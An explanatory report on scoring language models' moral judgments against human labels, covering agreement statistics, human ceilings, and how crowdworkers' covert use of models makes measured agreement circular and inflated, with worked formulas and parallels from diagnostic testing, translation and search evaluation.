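# Circular agreement between language models and people when the human answers were partly written by models

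## How models are scored against people's moral and opinion answers

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and many people now ask them for moral advice. Researchers therefore want to know how closely a model's answers to moral and political questions resemble people's answers. They ask people and the model the same questions and calculate how well the answers match. The set of answers credited to people is called the human reference. One answer to one question, such as "acceptable" or "4 out of 5", is called a label, and a person who supplies labels is called an annotator.

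A close match between a model's answers and the human answers is evidence about human values only if people wrote the human answers. If some annotators secretly let a language model answer for them, part of the match is between one model and another, which makes the test partly circular. How much this matters depends on how researchers turn the answers into a score.

### One question, from the annotators to the score

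ETHICS is a large collection of short moral scenarios. In one, a man says he deserves good publicity from a customer because he "sold him a nice truck", and the respondent judges whether that is reasonable to expect. For *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) selected 500 ETHICS scenarios, 100 from each of five areas of moral judgment, and collected new answers from people and models.

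Three annotators from a pool of five read each scenario. They were told to assume ordinary circumstances and add no facts. For the truck seller scenario, they could choose "reasonable" or "unreasonable", and all three chose "reasonable". The researchers then reduced the three labels to one by majority vote. When annotators split two to one, the score leaves out the third person's view.

The models also received task instructions and had to return one of the same two labels in a format that a program could read. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 all answered that the expectation was unreasonable, so each was marked wrong. With 100 scenarios about justice, one miss lowers a model's score by about one percentage point in that area and a fifth of a point overall. Claude scored 82.0% on justice and 88.9% overall. Readers of a paper tend to remember the overall score, which doesn't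 show how the annotators divided on any scenario.

Other studies use more respondents and combine their answers differently. *MoCa* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) collected 25 yes/no answers from online workers on each of 62 moral stories taken from psychology papers. It labeled a story "yes" if more than 60% of the workers said yes, "no" if fewer than 40% did, and "ambiguous" otherwise.

### Percentage agreement and Cohen's kappa

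Percentage agreement, the simplest score, is the percentage of items on which the model's label matches the label in the human reference.

Whether 70% is a good score depends on how easy it is to get without reading the questions. In Nie and colleagues' data, 29 of the 62 moral stories were classed as "ambiguous", so answering "ambiguous" every time would have scored 47%. GPT-4, the best of the models they tested in 2023, scored 41.9%.

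Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement, p_o, with the agreement p_e that two unrelated sets of answers would reach by chance if each kept its own proportions of yes and no:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Suppose a model and a human reference each call 50 of 100 actions acceptable, and their labels fall like this:

| | Reference: acceptable | Reference: not acceptable |
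|---|---|---|
| Model: acceptable | 35 | 15 |
| Model: not acceptable | 15 | 35 |

The model's answers match the human answers on 35 + 35 = 70 of the 100 items, so the observed agreement, p_o, is 0.70. By chance, both would answer "acceptable" with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and both would answer "not acceptable" with the same probability, so the expected agreement, p_e, is 0.50. Kappa is then (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40, which means the model's agreement is 40% of the way from chance to perfect. For balanced yes/no items, the formula simplifies to 2p_o − 1.

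Kappa is misleading when nearly all the answers are the same. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), two raters checked whether edits to 100 dilemmas had changed the intended feature. One rater said yes 100 times and the other 98 times. They agreed on 98% of the items, but chance agreement was also 98% (1.00 × 0.98), so kappa was zero, which here doesn't mean the raters were guessing.

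The chance term, p_e, can also make kappas misleading to compare, though less obviously. Machidon and colleagues report kappas of 0.849 to 0.857 for their three leading models, at agreements of 0.883 to 0.889. On balanced yes/no items, an agreement of 0.889 would give a kappa of only 0.78. The formula implies that their p_e was near 0.22, probably because they pooled five areas with different pairs of labels, which makes a chance match rarer. Their human annotators had an agreement of 0.881 and a kappa of 0.755 (Fleiss' kappa, a relative of Cohen's for more than two raters), which implies a p_e of about 0.51. The models' kappa is therefore about 0.1 higher than the annotators', mostly because of the difference in p_e, since the raw agreements are almost identical.

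### Correlation with the average rating

Many studies ask people and models to rate items on a scale. Researchers then usually average people's ratings of each item and compute the correlation, r, between those averages and the model's ratings. The correlation is 1 when the two increase together in a perfect straight line and 0 when they have no linear relation.

Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, used 30 short scenarios and a scale from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). Their 374 participants came from Prolific, a website through which researchers recruit paid volunteers for studies. Each participant rated either the original scenarios or a reworded set. The models got the same instruction plus some rated examples, and the researchers averaged ten runs of each query. Four of the original scenarios give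 the flavour:

| Scenario | People's average | GPT-4o-mini's average |
|---|---|---|
| Finds an expensive briefcase and tries to locate its owner | 3.36 | 3.64 |
| Pays off debts before buying things for themselves | 2.56 | 3.70 |
| Whips a pony for breaking loose | −1.96 | −3.58 |
| Executes surrendering enemy troops | −2.49 | −4.00 |

The correlation over these four rows is 0.99, even though the model's ratings differ from the human averages by 1.1 points on average and put the two good deeds in the opposite order. Adding a constant to every rating or stretching the scale doesn't change the correlation, and small reversals barely lower it when the ratings are spread widely across items.

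Over all 30 scenarios, the four models tested reached correlations of 0.97 to 0.99 with the published human averages. A model can score this high by doing little more than telling good acts from bad ones, because the scenarios are all plainly good or plainly bad, and none of the human averages lies between −1.96 and 2.40. A respondent who gave +4 to every good act and −4 to every bad one would also have reached 0.99.

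On the reworded scenarios, the correlations between models and people fell to between 0.46 and 0.64. In one scenario, a man cuts off an elder's beard "to shave him" instead of "to shame him". This change moved people's average rating from −2.94 to 0.48, but GPT-4o-mini's only from −3.90 to −3.82.

Such high correlations are still common. Schröder and colleagues set out to check an earlier correlation of 0.95 across 464 scenarios, and *Value Entanglement* (2026) reports correlations of 0.91 to 0.98 for three fairly small models. The number of items matters as well as their spread. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026), a study of judgments about whistleblowers, calculates each correlation from four averages. For one outcome, the plausible range covers most of the span from −1 to 1.

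None of these scores shows how the answers were produced. Lin (2024), in *Large language models as linguistic simulators and cognitive models in human research*, calls it a fallacy to infer from a close correlation that models and people judge by the same mechanism.

### Human–human agreement as a ceiling

People disagree with one another, so a model can't agree with all of them. Researchers commonly treat human–human agreement, which is how often two people give the same label, as the most that can be expected of a model. This is sensible, but it requires measuring human–human and model–human agreement in the same way, which researchers often don't do.

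On questions where 80% of people would say "acceptable" and 20% would not, two people picked at random agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). A model that always gives the more popular answer matches a random person 80% of the time. It matches the majority vote of three random people about 90% of the time, because the minority answer wins only about 10% of those votes. Both scores are well above the 68% "ceiling", even though the model needs no special insight into what people think to reach them.

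In the study by Machidon and colleagues, Claude's 88.9% measures agreement with a majority label, while the annotators' 88.1% measures agreement between pairs of individuals. These figures therefore can't show whether the model agrees with people as well as people agree with each other. That would require comparing the model with individual annotators too. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* makes this comparison for a narrower task, sorting written moral verdicts into categories. Kappa was 0.588 between human raters and averaged 0.411 between the raters and a model.

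With ratings, the ceiling, or highest correlation a model can be expected to reach, is the square root of the reliability. Reliability is a number from 0 to 1 that expresses how consistent the averages would be if one asked a new group of similar people. In *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox*, Conde, Grandury and colleagues (2025) give the example of a reliability of 0.8, which puts the ceiling at 0.89. Asking more people raises both numbers. The paper is about ratings of words, such as how familiar a word is, but the formula also applies to moral ratings. Conde, Grandury and colleagues also note that model ratings sometimes correlate with the human average better than a single person's do, as one would expect if a model's answer behaves more like an average than like an individual opinion.

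### No answer key outside the people asked

If an annotator writes that Sydney is the capital of Australia, anyone can look it up and remove the label, but nobody can look up the answer to the truck seller question. If two of the three annotators had clicked "unreasonable" by mistake, the majority label would have flipped and the three leading models would have earned a point each, and checking a reference work would not have revealed the mistake. A label on a value question is correct as data when it reports what the annotator thinks, but the label is usually the only evidence of what the annotator thinks.

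Researchers in the field know that the human answers they score models against are not answer keys. Machidon and colleagues use the majority label as a practical point of comparison and say explicitly that it is not moral truth. Nie and colleagues compute their score the same way as accuracy but call it "agreement" because they do not want to imply that a higher score is always better.

Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, drop the single label altogether because they argue that moral dilemmas rarely have one correct answer. They took 1,618 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where users ask strangers whether they behaved badly. For each dilemma, they compared the share of commenters who found the behaviour acceptable with the share of a model's repeated answers that judged it acceptable. If those shares are 60% and 90%, the gap is 0.30. The average gap for GPT models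 was 0.25. It was small where commenters nearly all agreed and grew to about 0.34 where they split almost evenly.

Researchers can catch bad labels fairly well on factual questions by looking for the annotator who disagrees with the rest, but this is less reliable on moral ones. In *Moral Safety in LLMs* (Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov, 2026), three people labeled 100 everyday dilemmas. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.92 on which option was better for the person described, which a reader can mostly tell from the text, and 0.71 on whether that person played a good, bad or neutral role, which requires a moral judgment. A lone dissenter is therefore better grounds for checking a label on the first question than on the second. Among the Reddit dilemmas of Russo and colleagues, near-even splits were about as common as near-unanimity. When opinion is that divided, a label that reflects nobody's sincere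 view can pass as one more opinion.

### Why the answers so often come from online workers

Each item needs several labels, and a benchmark may have thousands of items. Conde and colleagues suggest 10 to 20 raters per item for ordinary rating scales, and more where people's views diverge. Few university departments can recruit that many people to work in person. Online workers can label items from home at any hour, and Nie and colleagues say the appeal is that researchers get many examples in a short time.

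The researcher does not see who, or what, produced each answer. Some workers now pass their tasks to language models. Requiring a click for every item used to give some protection, because a worker could quickly paste a whole questionnaire into a chatbot but took longer to click through its replies. Conde and colleagues warn that this protection may no longer be reliable, because some apps automatically generate a model's answers to multiple-choice questions and rating scales.

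## What makes agreement between models and people circular

If two of the three annotators who read the truck seller scenario had pasted it into ChatGPT and entered its reply, "unreasonable", as their own, the majority label would have flipped, just as it would after two mistaken clicks. The three leading models would each have gained a point that they did not get under the annotators' own answers.

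Circular agreement is the part of measured agreement that exists because a model supplied the answer credited to a person. The contaminating model is the one whose answers are secretly used as human labels, and the tested model is the one the researcher is scoring. A match between the tested model and a label is circular if the contaminating model supplied the label and the label would otherwise have been different or absent.

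Replacing a person's label with a model's can raise, lower or leave unchanged the tested model's measured agreement. On a yes/no question, nothing changes if the person would have given the same answer. If the person would have answered differently, the tested model gains a match when it agrees with the contaminating model and loses one when it agrees with the person. Inflation is measured agreement minus true agreement, which is how often the tested model matches labels that people chose themselves. Suppose a model supplied 20 of 100 labels, and ten of those differ from what the workers would have answered. If the tested model matches the contaminating model on eight of the ten and the workers on two, circular agreement is eight percentage points, but inflation is only six because the two lost matches offset two of the gains.

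Some labels would not exist without a model. A worker may take a job only because a program can do it, and Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2025) point out in *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* that one participant can now run such programs in several studies at once. It then makes sense to compare these labels with those from the people who would otherwise have taken the jobs. This works for an average over many labels but not for a single label, because nobody knows who that person would have been.

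### Three premises and the objections to them

Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, raised the problem in the year after ChatGPT appeared. They warned that once paid workers use models, the workers' answers are no longer the human standard that researchers meant to buy. As an argument, this has three premises:

1. Some labels credited to people came from a language model.
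2. The tested model matches that model's labels more often than it matches people's own.
3. The evaluator counts every label as human.

If all three hold, measured agreement is higher than true agreement. The argument gives the direction of the error and leaves its size open.

The evidence that workers use models comes mostly from writing tasks. Veselovsky and colleagues paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to summarize medical abstracts. Using a program trained to recognize ChatGPT's summaries, they estimated that workers had produced 33–46% of the 46 summaries with a model's help. The estimate may not apply to moral labeling, where workers have less to gain from using a model because a label takes one click and a summary takes minutes. Veselovsky and colleagues say it is unclear how far their result extends to tasks that suit models less well.

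Rilla and colleagues report a similarly high figure from a pilot study on Prolific, where 45% of participants copied or pasted text on a page with an open question. But pasting is weak evidence of model use. In the Mechanical Turk study, workers pasted text into 41 of the 46 summaries, but the detection program, on its stricter setting, attributed only 15 of those to a model. Many workers had pasted passages from the abstract. The apps that answer multiple-choice questions automatically are better evidence that models also supply clicked labels, but they show only that workers can use models this way. The rate could be much lower for moral labels than for summaries. A low rate would make the inflation small, but it would not make the premise false.

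The premise about matching is an empirical claim about two particular models, and it may be false. Suppose the tested model and the contaminating model each match people on 80 of 100 yes/no items, and their 20 disagreements with the human labels are unrelated. They then match each other on only about 68 items: 64 where both agree with people and 4 where both disagree. Replacing human labels with the contaminating model's would lower the tested model's score. For the score to rise, both models must disagree with people on more than 10 of the same items, over half of each model's disagreements. The premise must also hold for the labels that workers submitted. If they used a model only for scenarios on which nearly everyone agrees, the model's labels would mostly be the ones people would have given.

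Screening participants lowers the contamination rate, the share of labels that a model determined, but the evaluator still counts whatever gets through as human. After their pilot, Rilla and colleagues blocked pasting, added tests meant to stop automated programs, and hid an instruction in white text that only a program would read. Sixteen participants, about 1.6%, followed the hidden instruction, and only 2 of them had a low score on the automated test, so the two checks caught largely different people. The researchers still found identical nonsensical answers from several participants who had passed every check. Denying that the labels are moral truth, as Machidon and colleagues do, doesn't solve the problem either, because that caveat is about whether the answers are right, while the premise is about who gave them.

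### Five situations that resemble covert substitution

In covert substitution, a model determines the label but the evaluator believes a person did. Five other situations involve both a model and human labels, but each lacks at least one of these two features.

| Situation | Who determined the label | What the evaluator knows |
|---|---|---|
| Covert substitution | The contaminating model | Believes a person did |
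| Worker sees a model's suggestion on screen | The worker, perhaps swayed | Usually put the suggestion there |
| Researcher openly uses a model to label | A model | Knows, and can say so |
| Model grades another model's answers | A model, as judge | Knows which model judged |
| Tested model saw the human labels in training | The worker | Often can't tell |
| A model changed the worker's opinion earlier | The worker | Usually doesn't know |

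If workers accept a model's visible suggestions without reading them, the model comes close to answering in their place. Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025) call this the rubber-stamp effect in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, a catalogue of ways model-based evaluation goes wrong. The evaluator at least has a record of what the model suggested and can check how often workers departed from it, but has no such record when a worker consults ChatGPT in another window.

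When researchers say that a model made the labels, readers can tell that the score measures agreement between two models. The same is true when a model acts as a judge, for instance by grading essays that other models wrote. Dietz and colleagues warn that such judges tend to prefer text from their own model family, even where people see no difference in quality. A researcher who suspects this bias can have a different model grade the same essays. But when people secretly submit a model's answers as their own, the researcher doesn't know which labels to collect again.

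The word "contamination" more often means that a model has seen test questions and their answers during training. In covert substitution, the answers instead pass from a model into the human reference. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, looked for signs of training contamination in MMLU, a large collection of exam-style questions. They searched the web for 513 of the questions, and for 13.8% they found much of the wording along with the correct answer. When they had GPT-4o rewrite 100 questions so that each described its subject indirectly, the average accuracy of six models fell from 61.5% to 54.5%. The drop is weak evidence of memorization, since indirect wording may simply make a question harder. The usual remedy for training contamination is to write new questions, but this doesn't prevent covert substitution if the workers who label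 them use a model.

Models can also change what people think. Rilla and colleagues cite research suggesting that people's spoken language has shifted since ChatGPT's release, and opinions may shift too. Suppose a worker discussed eating meat with a chatbot last year, changed her mind, and now answers a survey alone. Her label matches the chatbot's because the chatbot influenced her, but it reflects her own view, so a survey of present opinion should count it. The agreement is not circular, because circularity depends on what the label would have been if no model had supplied it, and no model supplied hers. However, a researcher studying what people would think in a world without chatbots would have to discount her answer.

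### Hard cases

Real workers use models in ways that fall between these categories. Rilla and colleagues describe a continuum, from a participant who gets help with wording to one who hands over the whole study, with no clear cutoff. A label is only one click, so labeling can often be classified more definitely, by whether the model determined the click.

**A worker uses a model only to translate.** A Polish speaker has a model translate a scenario from English, then reads it and chooses an answer. The judgment is hers, so the label represents her view of what she read, and any match with a tested model is real. However, the translation may change the scenario's meaning, and in the scenario about the elder's beard, one changed word moved people's ratings a long way. Such an error makes the label less accurate, but there is no general reason for it to push the label toward the tested model's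 answer. If the study also asks her to explain her answer and she has the explanation translated back, its wording is partly the model's, which is a larger problem for a researcher who studies how people justify their views.

Suppose a worker asks a model for an answer, thinks it over and agrees. If she would have entered the opposite answer had the model given it, the model determined the label. If she would have rejected a bad answer, the label is her own judgment, reached with advice. The agreement score can't distinguish these cases. Where the advice changed her mind, her label moves toward the model's answer exactly as it would have if she had copied it, and a related model being tested benefits equally. Her label still represents people in a weaker sense, since it shows what someone concludes after consulting a model, but most people whose views the researcher wants to estimate did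 not consult one about that scenario.

**A worker copies an answer she would have given anyway.** The label is the same with or without the model, so there is no circular agreement and the score is correct. The label still counts toward the contamination rate because a model determined it. A reference can therefore have a high contamination rate but little inflation, especially if most of its scenarios are easy. But the researcher has lost the evidence of what the worker thought, because she never gave her own opinion. The label is accurate only because that opinion happened to match the answer she copied.

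**A worker tells a model to answer as her.** She might give it her age, country and politics and ask what such a person would say. Rilla and colleagues note that participants can assign a model a persona to make its answers more credible, and that this can hide how similar the answers still are. If the persona works well, the labels come closer to her own answers and the inflation shrinks; otherwise they stay close to the model's usual answers. Either way, the label is a prediction of her opinion that she never confirmed. A researcher who scores another model against it measures how closely two models agree about her. Lin argues that researchers must check model answers against data from actual people, and a reference full of such predictions can't serve as that check.

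When three annotators decide a yes/no question by majority vote, a single label secretly written by a model can change the result only if the other two annotators disagree. Voting therefore protects the reference answers less on contested scenarios, where the researcher has most to learn from people, than on easy ones.

### Whether a model's answer can be the better label

A defender of model answers might say that workers who hurry through hundreds of scenarios click carelessly, while a model processes every word. *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (2023) similarly argues that people judging search results make mistakes and run short of time, and that models may eventually provide more judgments with greater consistency.

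This is a good reply when a label can be correct regardless of who wrote it. If a worker secretly asks a model for the capital of Australia and enters "Canberra", the worker has broken the rules, but the answer is still correct. Translation is similar, though less clear-cut. *REBEAL* (2026) describes an earlier method that adjusts scores to be fairer to translations that are better than the human reference. This adjustment makes sense because a bilingual reader can compare both translations with the original and judge which is better.

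A label in a survey of moral opinion only has to match what the respondent thinks. If a worker finds the truck seller's expectation reasonable, the label "unreasonable" is wrong for her, even if a model gave excellent reasons for it that could make it a better moral judgment. Lin also observes that developers design models to outperform the average person, which is a reason to expect the models' answers to differ from average people's.

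Neither a random click nor an answer copied from a model records a worker's opinion, but a model might guess that opinion better than a coin toss would. Suppose a tested model matches workers' sincere answers on 75% of yes/no items and the contaminating model's answers on 95%. It would score 50% against random clicks, which is 25 points too low, and 95% against the copied labels, which is 20 points too high. The copied labels give a slightly more accurate score in this case. They are worse for comparing models, though, because random clicks pull every model's score toward 50%, while copied labels favour models that resemble the contaminating model. Copied labels also look consistent, so a researcher has less reason to suspect them.

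A researcher who wants considered opinions can pay workers for more time or ask them for reasons. A researcher who wants correct moral answers can take them from any source, but must defend them as correct and can't claim that a high score shows agreement with people.

### The same fault in medicine, translation and search

Medical researchers have long known a version of this problem as incorporation bias. They measure a diagnostic test's accuracy by comparing its results with a reference standard, the best available way of establishing who has the disease. If the test result helps to decide the reference diagnosis, they are partly comparing the test with itself. *Understanding the Direction of Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Test Accuracy* (Kohn, Carpenter and Newman, 2013) gives the example of a study that reported how well a blood protein, troponin T, predicted major cardiac events. Those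 events included heart attacks, which the study had defined by a raised level of troponin T.

In another of their examples, two cardiologists reviewed patients' chest X-rays and other records to decide which patients had heart failure. The study found that an enlarged heart on the X-ray was the best clinical predictor of heart failure. Kohn and colleagues argue that this shows only how much weight the cardiologists gave to heart size. They say a study that uses the doctor's diagnosis as its standard measures how well the test predicts that diagnosis. In the same way, a score against a contaminated reference measures how well a model predicts what workers submit.

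Karch, Koch and colleagues (2016) simulated the effect in *Partial verification bias and incorporation bias affected accuracy estimates of diagnostic studies* for a protein test that is part of the standard diagnosis of Creutzfeldt–Jakob disease, a rare brain disorder. In the scenario they considered most realistic, 4,500 of 5,000 patients did not have the disease. The protein test was wrongly positive for 1,350 of them, and the standard diagnosis was also wrong for 400 of those. When the researchers scored the test against the standard diagnosis, those 400 shared errors counted as correct results. The test's sensitivity (the share of sick patients it detects) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears) were both about five percentage points too high.

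The test's sensitivity came out too high in more than three quarters of 378 simulated scenarios, but the error ranged from −26 to +24 points. According to Kohn and colleagues, when a reference standard is sometimes wrong, a test looks better than it is if its errors coincide with the standard's, and worse if the two sets of errors are independent. The same rule applies to the 68-item example above, with departures from people's answers in place of diagnostic errors.

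The medical parallel is exact only when the tested model and the contaminating model are the same. If they are different models that tend to give the same answers, the situation is closer to one that *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* (Alkhattab and Bokhary, 2026) distinguishes from incorporation bias. The paper reviews 44 studies of programs that detect inflammation around the roots of teeth. In 34 of them, the reference was a person's reading of the same image that the program had analysed, or the review could not establish an independent reference. The program's result had not influenced the reader, but both could miss what the image didn't show. One commercial product detected 92.3% of cases according to readers of the same images and 47.9% according to separate three-dimensional scans. The paper presents these figures as an illustration,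 not an estimate of the usual gap. It recommends calling such results agreement with expert readers unless the reference comes from information the program did not use.

A translator who corrects a machine's draft is a closer parallel to a worker who submits a model's answer. Translation agencies often ask for such corrections, and researchers sometimes use the corrected text as the human reference. *StalePO* (2026) examined 24,220 English passages translated into Hindi in this way. The corrected text was closer to the old system's draft in 55.3% of passages and closer to a newer model's translation in 23.7%. The difference alone doesn't prove that the draft influenced the translators, because their unaided translations might also have been closer to the old system's. *StalePO* argues that the translators kept much of the draft's wording. It also reports that scoring against the corrected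 text reversed the quality ranking, with better translations scoring worse because they differed from the draft.

The effect depends on the scoring method. *Trained MT Metrics Learn to Cope with Machine-translated References* (2023) cites a finding that corrected machine drafts seemed to inflate BLEU, a score based on shared word sequences, but not COMET, a score from a program trained to assess translations. Percentage agreement on moral labels is more like BLEU because it counts only identical answers. *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (2020) suggests that raters in a 2019 competition may have marked down a human translation because it differed from the reference, which was another person's translation. This could have helped the best machine system appear equal to people.

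In search, evaluation becomes circular when one model both ranks documents and judges how relevant they are. *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* (2026) notes that many researchers have warned about this but few have measured it. Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, simulated it with 75 systems from a 2024 search competition. They reordered each system's results using relevance labels from Umbrela, a tool built on a language model, and then scored the new order against the same labels. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 out of 1, but those same systems scored between 0.68 and 0.72 against human judgments. Among the top 60 systems, the share of pairs that Umbrela and the human judges ranked in opposite order rose from about 8% to 18%. People had judged results for only 27 of the competition's 301 queries, so the exact figures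 are uncertain, but a gap of more than 0.2 is hard to explain by chance.

The reordering also improved the systems' scores under the human judgments. Umbrela was good at finding relevant documents, but the circular score greatly exaggerated how good the reordered systems were. Clarke and Dietz could separate the real improvement from the exaggeration because the competition kept human and model judgments in separate files. A researcher who unknowingly bought both kinds of judgment from the same workers could not do this.

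## How to calculate the inflation

A researcher can calculate how much model-written labels would change a score without knowing which labels they are, given how many there are and how closely the tested model resembles the one that wrote them. The formulas below for moral labels are original to this report, not published findings, but statisticians use the same mathematics for faulty survey answers and imperfect medical tests. Nearly all the formulas assume that model-written labels fall on items at random, but workers may use models more for some items than for others.

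### A weighted average of two agreements

M is the tested model, G is the contaminating model, H is the set of labels people chose themselves, and c is the contamination rate. True agreement is a(M,H), and model–model agreement is a(M,G), which is how often M matches G.

In a contaminated reference, a share 1 − c of the labels came from people, and M matches those at the rate a(M,H). The remaining share c came from G, and M matches those at the rate a(M,G). The measured score is the weighted average:

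measured agreement = (1 − c) · a(M,H) + c · a(M,G)

Subtracting a(M,H) from both sides leaves the inflation:

inflation = c · [a(M,G) − a(M,H)]

To follow one case through the different scores, suppose that M matches people on 70% of items and that G supplied 30% of the labels. If M is closely related to G, such as a later version of the same model, it might match G on 95% of items. An unrelated model might match G on 85%. These numbers are only illustrative.

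| | Close relative of G | Unrelated model |
|---|---|---|
| True agreement, a(M,H) | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Model–model agreement, a(M,G) | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Matches on people's labels | 0.7 × 0.70 = 0.490 | 0.7 × 0.70 = 0.490 |
| Matches on G's labels | 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.285 | 0.3 × 0.85 = 0.255 |
| Measured agreement | 0.775 | 0.745 |
| Inflation | 0.075 | 0.045 |

The unrelated model gains too, because it still matches G more often than it matches people. The two models are equally close to people, but the related model now appears three points better. If both had matched G equally often, contamination would have left them tied. *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* reports a similar result from simulations of medical tests, where the estimated difference between two tests was badly wrong only when one of them strongly shared the reference's errors and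 the other did not. If two models differ enough in how often they match G, the worse one can even rank first.

Since a(M,G) can't exceed 1, the inflation can't exceed c · [1 − a(M,H)], which is nine points here. This maximum is larger for models that agree less with people. For a model that matches people 90% of the time, it is only three points at the same contamination rate.

For balanced yes/no items, kappa equals 2 × agreement − 1, so the inflation is twice as large in kappa as in raw agreement. The relative's kappa rises from 0.40 to 0.55, and the unrelated model's to 0.49. Some researchers apply the same formula whatever the mix of answers and call the result PABAK, or prevalence-adjusted kappa. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), for example, reports a PABAK of 0.853 for an agreement of 92.6%. Ordinary kappa depends slightly on the mix. If people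 call half the actions acceptable but G and its relative each call 70% acceptable, chance agreement rises slightly and the relative's kappa is 0.53 instead of 0.55.

### What "at random" means

The weighted average is correct only if M is as likely to match the person, and as likely to match G, on the items where G supplied the label as on the rest.

*Skip sequencing* (Manski and Molinari, 2008) models a reported survey answer as wy + (1 − w)e, where y is the true answer, e is an erroneous one, and w is 1 when the survey records the truth and 0 when it records the error. For moral labels, y is the person's own answer and e is G's. Econometricians call this contaminated sampling if errors occur independently of the true answer, and corrupted sampling if they may depend on it.

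An example from a survey of older people shows how much the assumption of independence matters. In the survey, 7.3% said they needed help with bathing. If up to a quarter of the answers could be wrong, the true share could be as high as 32.3% if the errors could fall anywhere, but at most 9.7% if they were independent of the truth.

Workers who copy answers to some questions and answer the rest honestly may come close to the random case. In *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) assume that each worker reports her own answer with some fixed probability and otherwise clicks randomly or copies a model. They consider this more realistic than elaborate cheating, such as forming an opinion, also asking a model, and entering "yes" if either answer is yes. The formula would not hold for a worker who cheated that way, because G's answer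 would replace hers only when she would have said no and G says yes.

### Shared departures on yes/no questions

The weighted average gives the size of the inflation but doesn't show which items produce it. When there are only two possible answers, we can identify those items.

Only the items on which G departs from the person's answer matter. On those, M must match exactly one of the two, because there is no third answer. Let e be the share of items on which G departs from the person, and s the share of those departures that M shares. On the departures, M matches G at the rate s and the person at the rate 1 − s, so the difference between its two agreements is e · s − e · (1 − s). This gives:

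inflation = c · e · (2s − 1)

The measured agreement is higher than the true agreement only if s is above one half. At one half, the gained and lost matches cancel, and below one half the measured agreement is lower than the true agreement.

In the running example, suppose G also matches people on 70% of items, so that e is 0.30. Over 1,000 items, the answers then fall like this:

| | Close relative of G | Unrelated model |
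|---|---|---|
| Both models match the person | 675 | 625 |
| Both depart from the person | 275 | 225 |
| Only M departs | 25 | 75 |
| Only G departs | 25 | 75 |

The relative shares 275 of G's 300 departures, so s is 0.917. The unrelated model shares 225, so s is 0.75. The formula then gives 7.5 and 4.5 points, as before. It also separates circular agreement from inflation. The relative's circular agreement is c · e · s, or 8.25 points, and comes from labels that G changed to the relative's answer. Its inflation is 7.5 points because it loses 0.75 points on labels that it would have matched if the person had answered.

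If the two models' departures were unrelated, M would depart on 30% of the items where G departs, the same rate as elsewhere. Then s would be 0.30 and measured agreement would fall to 0.664. So if a tested model matches people more than half the time, contamination by a model with unrelated departures makes it look worse than it is.

Contamination does little harm when G already matches people on nearly all items. If G matches them on 95% of items, e is 0.05, and with c at 0.30, even a tested model identical to G would gain only 1.5 points.

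The formula applies to any reference with errors in it, because c · e is the share of wrong labels in the reference, and it matches published examples from other fields. Foody (2023), in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, simulated a classifier that was right 80% of the time and scored it against a reference in which 10% of the labels were wrong. The classifier's apparent accuracy was 0.90 when it shared every error and 0.74 when the errors were independent. The formula gives both figures, with s equal to 1 in the first case and 0.2 in the second.

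*A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives a constructed example in which one person in five is sick. The reference test misses half of the sick but never gives a false alarm, so 10% of its results are wrong. The new test detects 80% of the sick, but when the two tests tend to miss the same patients, it appears to detect 96%. These figures imply that the new test shares only 36% of the reference's errors. That is less than half, so its overall agreement with the reference is still about three points lower than its true accuracy. Similarly, a moral score could be too high on the items labeled "unacceptable" and too low overall, so a researcher who reports each answer separately also needs to calculate the inflation for each answer.

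Medical statisticians call the condition that s exceeds one half a "tendency to wrongly agree." In *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (2022), this means that when the reference test is wrong about a patient, the other test is more likely to be wrong than right. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) covers the opposite case. It proves that if a classifier picks the true label more often than any given wrong one on items where the reference is wrong, its agreement with the reference is a lower bound on its real accuracy. A researcher who knew that s was below one half could therefore treat a contaminated score as a cautious estimate. But s is hard to know because it depends on the answers that G replaced.

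With more than two possible answers, M can differ from both G and the person. Let t be the share of G's departures on which M matches the person. The inflation is then c · e · (s − t), so the score rises whenever s is greater than t, even if s is below one half. On a five-point scale, for instance, if M matches G on 40% of G's departures, the person on 25%, and neither on 35%, the inflation is 0.15 · c · e.

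### Two reasons models depart from people together

A high s can mean that the models share a bias, but models can also depart from the human answers together just because they lack the variation found among people.

If everybody labels a set of items "acceptable" and both models label them "not acceptable", the models share a bias. They incorrectly predict people's judgments, and contamination hides the error by putting some of the models' answers into the reference.

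If 70% of people say "acceptable" and 30% say "not acceptable" on every item, and both models always say "acceptable", then both give the majority answer but disagree with the same 30% of labels. So s is 1, and at a contamination rate of 0.30 the measured agreement rises from 0.70 to 0.79, the largest inflation the formula allows. A model that gives one fixed answer per item can match at most 70% of these people's labels, so it could not score 0.79 if people had written the whole reference.

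These two cases can produce the same measured score, but the first makes the models look closer to the typical human answer than they are, while the second makes people look more uniform than they are. To tell the cases apart, researchers need several sincere human labels per item, which show whether a model differs from most people or only from a minority.

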